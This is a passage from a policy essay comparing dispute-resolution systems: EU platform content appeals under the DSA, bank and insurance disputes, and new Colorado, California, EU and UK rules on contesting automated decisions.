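| Default decision for the user, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
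| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users therefore won 88% of all decisions but 59% of those in which somebody looked at the content. The 59% figure overstates how often wrongly penalised users won, because it includes people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. Among people trying to restore their own content, the Centre overturned 52% of the decisions it could review. For suspended accounts it overturned 35%, but it received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

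A default ruling would be a fair result if the platform then restored the account, but the outside bodies' decisions aren't binding. Platforms only have to engage with them in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a German body where some of them work. Disputes ended in line with its recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. People got what they asked for in 69% of disputes with TikTok and under 7% with Meta.

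The fees help to explain this. At ADR Center's prices, a platform saves €250 by conceding early. Otherwise, it owes €500 whether it defends its decision properly, sends nothing, or ignores the result. As in the Dutch compensation scheme, the risk of losing gives the operator little reason to produce its evidence, here because a platform that loses can leave its decision in place.

Platforms also dispute which cases count. The ODS Network, an association of the outside bodies, complains in its *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026) that some platforms classify suspensions as responses to "behaviour" rather than content, which would put them outside Article 21. The Network accepts this classification for hacking or fake engagement. But it says platforms have used it to exclude thousands of cases, including suspensions for repeatedly posting forbidden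 content, and that their refusals are often standard letters with no facts about the user. A bank similarly benefits when it classifies a loss as authorised.

Some refusals may be better justified. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes a YouTube spokesperson who said that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the centre and begun to send it content. The outside bodies also benefit from a broad reading of the law, because they earn nothing from disputes they have to turn away.

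Regulators have put more pressure on the internal stage. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram apparently couldn't add an explanation or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The campaign group HateAid had been testing platforms' reporting and complaint routes since April 2024, and its *Rights without reach* (2025) found "serious deficiencies". On November 30, 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises to improve its complaint system legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

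Nothing comparable yet makes platforms comply with the outside bodies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside consultants completed in November 2026, concluded that the system works but depends on good-faith cooperation. It listed information exchange, fees and the implementation of decisions among the problems. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reported that the Commission invited public comments on December 4 for a wider evaluation of the Act.

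### How the systems compare

| System | Who must start | Who must prove | Who pays the forum | Meanwhile | Does one finding correct similar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electronic payments | Customer | Bank, that she authorised the transfer | Bank investigates; court if she sues | Money back after 10 business days | No |
| UK Financial Ombudsman | Customer, after complaining to the firm | Neither side formally; the Ombudsman investigates | Firms, and representatives in some cases | Usually no change | Not automatically, but firms must look for recurring faults |
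| EU platforms, internal complaint | User | Platform must give reasons | Platform | Penalty usually stays | No |
| EU platforms, outside body | User | Platform loses by default if it sends nothing | Platform | Penalty usually stays | No |
| Medicare Advantage | Patient for the first appeal, insurer for the second | Mostly the patient and her doctor | Insurer, then taxpayers | Patient usually waits without care | No |
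| Marketplace insurance | Patient both times | Mostly the patient and her doctor | Insurer | Patient usually waits without care | No |

Only the payment rules give people their money during the dispute, and only Medicare Advantage makes the operator take the case further. In every system, the person affected has to notice the error and start the dispute. A bank customer can do this fairly easily because her statement lists every transfer and she knows which ones she made, but a patient may not know whether her insurer should have covered a treatment.

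These systems are weakest at correcting an error for people who did not dispute it. If a software fault wrongly suspends 5,000 accounts and 10 people win their disputes, a platform can restore those 10 accounts and leave the rest suspended. British financial rules go furthest by directing firms to look for the causes of complaints and consider affected customers who did not complain. However, the firm itself does the search, and each affected customer it finds costs it money.

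### Prices, withdrawal and unfounded claims

Operators can pass these costs on to their customers. The Ombudsman's fees and levy come to at most £267 million, or about £5 a year for each adult in the UK. If customers pay all of it, they are in effect buying insurance against having to fight a bank alone. That seems a good bargain, although customers of careful firms pay part of the costs that careless firms create.

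The objection is more serious for the DSA. If all 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025 had led to a €500 decision, the bill would have been €7.5 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. But if people had taken 1% of their rejected complaints outside, the bill would have been about €138 million. Many of those disputes would have concerned a single post or comment, and on Posner's reasoning it makes little sense to spend €500 correcting an error that did €20 of harm. A short preliminary review would cost less and leave more money for disputes over suspended accounts.

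Operators can also withdraw from the market or fail. Wonga, a British payday lender, collapsed in 2018 after a surge of compensation claims over loans people couldn't afford to repay, and the customers it owed got back about 4p in the pound. Making the operator pay doesn't help people if it has no money left. Wonga's customers also lost a source of credit, though some would say the market was better off without it. A large bank or platform is much less likely to leave, because it would give up millions of customers to avoid a modest fee.

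The complaint about unfounded claims has the most evidence behind it. Drawing on their work with an industry group of platforms, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that free filing rewards quantity over quality. The idea behind Article 21 came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside appeal made platforms' decisions more accurate. But users in that experiment paid a significant fee, refunded only if they won. The final law allows a small refundable fee, but no dispute body now charges one. Users can choose among eleven bodies, so a body that charges will lose users to one that doesn't. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

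User Rights rejected as inadmissible 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, so there is clearly some waste. But about half of those rejections were for disputes outside Article 21, which suggests that filers were confused about the rules more than dishonest. A refundable €10 fee would probably discourage careless filing without deterring many people with a suspended business account.

But a fee wouldn't make Meta send the content or restore an account. The experiment also assumed that the outside decision was binding, a requirement the final law dropped along with the fee. Restoring the fee alone would charge users for decisions that one of the largest platforms mostly ignores. The Ombudsman's approach seems better because it keeps complaints free for consumers and charges professionals, who file often enough to know which cases are weak.

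### How far the comparison shows cause and effect

These systems handle very different disputes, and nobody assigned people or companies to them at random, so comparing them can't show that provisional credit makes banks more accurate or that the Ombudsman's fees make lenders treat people better. A bank may refund an $800 withdrawal because it fears losing a customer, whatever the law requires.

Medicare Advantage insurers are supposed to automatically forward every refusal they uphold on appeal to an outside reviewer, and it is hard to think of anything else that would raise the share reviewed from a few percent to nearly all. It is less clear whether forwarding makes patients healthier or leads insurers to refuse less. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse their own refusals far more often than marketplace insurers do, perhaps because they know an outsider will check. But they also cover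 older people and mostly decide before treatment, so the forwarding rule may explain little of the difference.

TikTok and Meta faced the same law and the same dispute body, so the duty to pay can't by itself explain whether a platform complies. Their disputes may differ, and Meta's include many suspensions that it says fall outside the law, but the gap between 90% and 13% compliance is too large for that alone to explain. Credit bureaus followed a similar pattern after Equifax came under a binding order and its competitors did not. Charging the operator appears to work best when someone can also force it to carry out the decision.

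Hungary may provide a better test of filing fees. Its dispute body stopped charging in March 2026, while two other bodies that accept disputes in Hungarian were already free. If its caseload rose faster than theirs and a smaller share of its users won, the fee had probably been keeping out weak cases. If the share who won stayed the same, the fee had been keeping out good cases too.

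## What AI laws now require of operators and of individuals

The protections for bank customers and Medicare Advantage patients come from industry-specific rules. Newer laws on automated decisions cover many kinds of operator, from landlords to employers, but mostly require less of each. They typically require a notice, an explanation, and a human review for people who request one. Colorado's and California's rules take effect on January 1, 2027, so they have no track record yet.

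### Colorado: review where it is "commercially reasonable"

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026. The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies when the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, even if the software doesn't make the decision alone.

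Suppose a landlord rejects a woman's rental application because of a score from such software. He must give notice that he uses the software, which he can do with a prominent public posting. Within 30 days of rejecting her, he must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain her rights, and tell her how to find out who developed the software and where its data came from. She can then ask to see and correct the data, and can request a meaningful human review, which the landlord must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

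The act defines meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to approve, change or override the decision, who:

- considers relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in conducting the review;
- does not default to the software's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

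This definition is demanding, but it doesn't cover how much time a reviewer has. A reviewer with training and authority could still be as rushed as TransUnion's dispute staff.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems, run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact, even if nobody complained. Colorado dropped these duties, and the law firm Davis Polk describes the new act as focusing instead on transparency and disclosure. The 2024 act would also have provided human review on appeal where "technically feasible". It is harder for an operator to dispute whether a review is technically feasible than whether it is worth the money.

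Some of the systems in the earlier court cases might fall outside the new act. The act exempts technology used for fraud prevention, which could include a system like Michigan's MiDAS. It covers decisions about public benefits but defines an operator as a person "doing business in Colorado", so it is unclear whether a state agency counts. It largely exempts organisations covered by federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except when they act as employers. According to the National Law Review, a separate Colorado law on AI in health insurance coverage decisions takes effect on the same day.

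Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the operator 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 800 hours a year. The act will be in force for only half of that year, so later budgets may be larger, but an office with those resources can't pursue many individual refusals.

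People can still sue under older laws, such as those against discrimination. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the operator and the software developer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This helps with the "many hands" problem. But a person whom a lender turns down because of someone else's debt usually has no discrimination claim, and the act gives her no other way to recover her losses.

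### What Colorado's draft rules would add

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the act takes effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The first full draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on August 11 and would shift more of the work to operators:

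- The explanation must give the specific main reasons for the decision, as well as the software's role.
- If the operator got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the individual's word is enough to establish an error.
- An operator that refuses a review must prove with specific evidence that it would not be commercially reasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic need, such as housing, the rules presume that a review is reasonable.
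- Where possible, the operator must suspend the adverse decision during correction and review.
- The operator must finish the review within 45 days and can't use automated decision-making technology to do it.

An operator that asks for a notarised affidavit to confirm someone's identity would also have to pay for the notary.

Rebecca Sheppard's case is a useful test because she lives in Colorado. If a lender's software refused her a mortgage because of her ex-husband's student loan, she could send the lender the account manager's letter, and a human reviewer would have to consider it, which the credit bureaus seem not to have done. But the lender would correct only its own records. The loan would remain in the bureaus' files, where other lenders could find it. The lender might also argue that the bureau's report is a document supporting the entry, in which case her word alone would not be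 enough.

One of the draft's examples shows how little a review may involve. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and the software refuses her. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the required level, and under the draft, no further review is necessary. If her score was low because of someone else's debt, the reviewer would not find out. She would have to discover the error herself and get the data corrected first.

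The process can also be slow. If the operator takes the full 30 days to explain its decision, then 45 days each to provide the data, act on a correction and complete a review, those steps alone take 165 days. Suspending the decision in the meantime would protect a tenant whose lease is up for renewal, but not a job applicant, because the employer will probably have hired someone else before the process ends.

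The department issued a revised draft on October 6, so the final rules may differ. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) says the revised draft still required operators to name each source of their data and to disclose a person's final score on request. The department also said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while operators adjust. Crenshaw wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that wants lighter rules.

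### California: opt out or appeal

California's rules, issued under its consumer privacy law, cover fewer operators than Colorado's act. They apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no minimum size for operators and includes nonprofits, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

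A business covered by the California rules must tell people about the system before using it. The business must also choose either to let them opt out in favour of another process or to let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An opt-out gives more protection because it works before any harm occurs, but a person has to judge in advance whether the software will treat her worse than a human would. An appeal puts her in much the same position as someone in Colorado.

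Colorado and California both define proper human involvement, but for different purposes. In Colorado, an operator may owe a person meaningful human review after an adverse decision. In California, a system falls outside the rules if a member of staff knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

A business that puts a qualified employee in the process therefore owes the applicant no appeal under these rules. This would be reasonable if such employees caught most errors, but Green and Chen's experiment suggests that they might not. The employee would also review the case without hearing from the applicant, who may be the only person who knows that the data are wrong.

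California exempts hiring and admissions software from the duty to offer an opt-out or appeal if the software only assesses a person's ability to perform, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant would struggle to check any of these conditions. She can't sue over a violation either, because California's privacy law allows private suits only over certain data breaches.

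### The European Union: a ban with exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An operator that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

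The Court of Justice of the European Union closed a large gap in Article 22 in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. SCHUFA disclosed the applicant's score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making a decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it did not calculate.

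The SCHUFA judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so the operator has to make sure an exception applies before it uses the system. But in Colorado, an operator may automate any decision that other laws allow, and the affected person has to ask for a review.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the procedure had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an operator could explain how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote point out that such an explanation does little to reveal false data. The GDPR partly addresses this by letting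 people obtain a copy of their data, normally free and within a month.

Dun & Bradstreet also changed who decides whether something is a trade secret. An operator that withholds information on that ground must submit it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. Under Colorado's act, the operator can withhold a trade secret and need only tell the person it has done so.

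Under the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of her personal data can require the operator to stop using it, with some exceptions, while the operator checks it. This could keep a false debt from affecting another decision in the meantime, but it doesn't restore a cancelled loan or reopen a refused application.

She can also sue for financial losses and distress. The operator has to show that it followed the data protection rules, but she has to prove that a violation caused her harm. In many European countries the losing side pays some or all of the winner's legal costs, which helps her if she wins but adds to her risk. She can complain to the data protection regulator for free. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case went to court over a phone contract costing €10 a month, which few people would do. Her case produced a clearer rule for everyone, but her own benefit hardly justified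 the cost.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing some of these rights. An operator could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. It could also refuse requests from people who abuse their right to see their data for purposes other than data protection. Businesses complain that some people make such requests mainly to pressure them. But an operator could also call it abuse when a worker or borrower requests data she needs to prove a case.

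Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, even if a human made the final decision. If the person asks, the operator must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not require the operator to correct the data, review the decision or suspend it.

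Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission's 2025 proposals would postpone the main duties for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, but they do not list Article 86 among the provisions to be postponed. People could then have a right to an explanation up to 16 months before developers had to provide the documentation that operators need to give a good one. An operator might also argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, because the provision that classifies them would be postponed too.

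### Damages: what Europe's product liability rules leave out

The EU's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

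A new Product Liability Directive contains similar tools and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. Posner defended a similar exception to the usual burden of proof.

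However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under its preamble, purely economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so a wrongful refusal of credit, a benefit or a job is not covered. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became ill after a refusal might try to claim. She would have to persuade a court that the software was unsafe, not just that it was wrong about her.

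The withdrawn directive would have been broader because it could have applied to any loss covered by a country's existing fault rules. Without it, Europe has made it easier for someone injured by a robot lawnmower to prove her claim, but not for someone whose bank's software wrongly flags her as a defaulter.

### Britain and US federal agencies

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, operators have been able to automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Individuals' rights after a decision are largely unchanged. The operator must still tell them about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

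In UK law, a decision counts as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which ministers can define further. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has told organisations in its AI guidance that reviewers must not simply approve the software's recommendation and must have the authority and competence to reject it. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. People can still sue for compensation.

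For US federal agencies, the main rule is a White House memorandum from April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It requires agencies that use high-impact AI to offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can use their existing appeal procedures and should avoid burdening individuals unnecessarily. They had a year to comply, and officials can waive the requirement for a particular system.

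The memorandum is a binding White House instruction to federal agencies, so an individual can't sue under it. She has to rely on due process or the statute that governs her benefit. The memorandum also doesn't apply to state agencies, which ran the systems behind the lawsuits in Michigan, Tennessee and Florida.

Under all of these rules, operators pay for their own reviews, and individuals receive no compensation for the hours they spend on a challenge. The rules differ more on the other questions.

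| Rule | Who must start | Who must prove | What happens meanwhile | Can the individual sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Operator explains; individual requests correction and review | Act mostly silent; August draft puts much of it on the operator | Act silent; August draft suspends the decision where possible | No |
| California | Operator gives notice; individual opts out or appeals | Mostly unspecified | Decision usually stands | No |
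| GDPR | Ban applies automatically; individual contests | Operator shows it followed the rules; individual proves harm | Limits on using disputed data; decision usually stands | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Individual asks for an explanation | Unspecified | Decision stands | The Act creates no damages claim |
| UK data protection law | Operator informs; individual contests | Much as under the GDPR | Much as under the GDPR | Yes |
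| US federal memorandum | Individual, usually | Depends on the benefit | Depends on the benefit | No |

### Using credit-reporting law against hiring scores

Some American job applicants are trying to get stronger rights from a much older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which has never been limited to credit. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, they are suing a company that sells software employers use to assess applicants. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications. They argue that these assessments are consumer reports under the Act. Erin Kistler, one of the plaintiffs, said that employers give her no feedback, "so I can't address the issues", the National Law Review reports.

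If the court agrees, companies like Eightfold could have to set up dispute and reinvestigation procedures, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Employers might also have to warn applicants before rejecting them because of a score. Applicants could correct errors while the job was still open, whereas Colorado's review will often come too late for that. They could also sue for damages and lawyers' fees under the Act.

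Eightfold denies the allegations. In April 2026, it asked a federal court in California to dismiss the case, arguing that it only provides software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its final brief on the motion, filed in July, it added that it does not compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that it compiles their personal data without proper disclosure or consent. The source of the data matters because applicants who supplied most of it themselves might count as controlling what the software assesses, according to ZwillGen.

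The CFPB had supported part of the plaintiffs' theory. FindLaw reports that the agency said in a 2024 circular that employers who use information from third parties can be subject to the Act, but withdrew the circular in May 2025. Courts can still reach the same conclusion, but the plaintiffs can no longer cite the agency's current position as support.

Even if the plaintiffs win, a right to dispute a hiring score might not achieve much, judging by the record of credit-report disputes. It would work best for plain factual errors, such as a missing degree. An applicant who objects to being called an introvert would struggle to meet the test in *Sessa*, because such a label is hard to verify. But she could at least see what the employer saw, and a lawyer could bring one case on behalf of thousands of people.

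### The case for light duties

Business groups object to the cost and timetable of the Colorado rules. At a hearing on October 26, 2026, technology, banking and other groups asked the attorney general for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asks for at least a year after the final rules appear and points out that the department has published no quantitative estimate of their cost. The request for a delay is reasonable, since operators may see the final rules only weeks before they apply.

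Reviews could become expensive where software handles many applications. In one example in Colorado's August draft, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the other 77 are entitled to an explanation. If one in five of them asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would spend almost eight hours on reviews for a single vacancy, which could use up much of the time the software saved. A review would also do little good if the job had already gone to someone else, so the money would probably be better spent checking the software before hiring.

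CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warns that broad wording could "chill AI innovation" and argues that Colorado should move closer to California's narrower definition. A small company may well give up a useful tool if it can't tell whether the law applies. Colorado's draft partly addresses this by making an operator's size and capacity relevant to whether a review is commercially reasonable. CCIA's argument supports clear definitions better than it supports California's, which lets operators avoid the rules by adding an employee who may catch few errors.

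One dispute is over who must prove that software influenced a decision. Colorado's October draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw objects that this presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion, and so penalises accurate software. But the operator can rebut the presumption with records showing an independent review, while the individual has no such records. Without the presumption, an operator could avoid its duties by saying that a human agreed with the software.

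Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by humans, such as a minimum income. These tools are easier to understand than a model trained on data, and an applicant may need only the threshold to check the result. But excluding them would remove the rules' protection against the kind of system with the worst documented record, since Robodebt and MiDAS did much of their damage by applying simple rules to misleading data.

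The trade-secret argument is strongest for fraud detection, where people could use the details to avoid being caught, and weaker for a person's own score. Crenshaw says that disclosing scores could help competitors or fraudsters work out how a model operates, but US lenders have had to disclose the credit score behind a refusal since 2011, and credit scoring businesses have survived. The EU lets a regulator or court examine the secret. This protects the company without letting it decide whether its own claim is valid, although someone has to pay for the examination.

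### The case that rights on request leave the cost where it was

Consumer groups think Colorado's draft rules require too little of operators. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the attorney general in October 2026 that many of the rules would let operators "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. To use the state's new rights, an affected person must read the notice, request her data, find the error and write back. If Coloradans requested reviews as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, nearly nine in ten refusals would never be reviewed.

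In the earlier worked example, individuals bore $2.125 million when contesting a decision cost $150 and reviewers corrected half of the errors. If such rights cut the cost of contesting to $90 through better explanations and access to data, all 5,000 wronged people would have reason to contest, including those with only $200 at stake. They would spend $450,000 doing so, and the half whose reviews failed would lose another $1.5 million. Individuals would still bear $1.95 million, only 8% less than before.

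If reviewers corrected 90% of errors at the same $90 cost, individuals would bear $750,000, or 65% less. The definition of meaningful human review may therefore matter more than the notices, if someone checks whether operators follow it. In Colorado, the attorney general has to do the checking, because a person who gets a careless review can't sue over it.

The act will produce little information about whether reviews work. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions he has brought and how many operators he has given time to fix violations. The act doesn't require him to report how many people asked for a review or how many got the decision overturned. The August draft would require operators to record each review and whether it overturned the decision, so the state could collect these figures at little extra cost.
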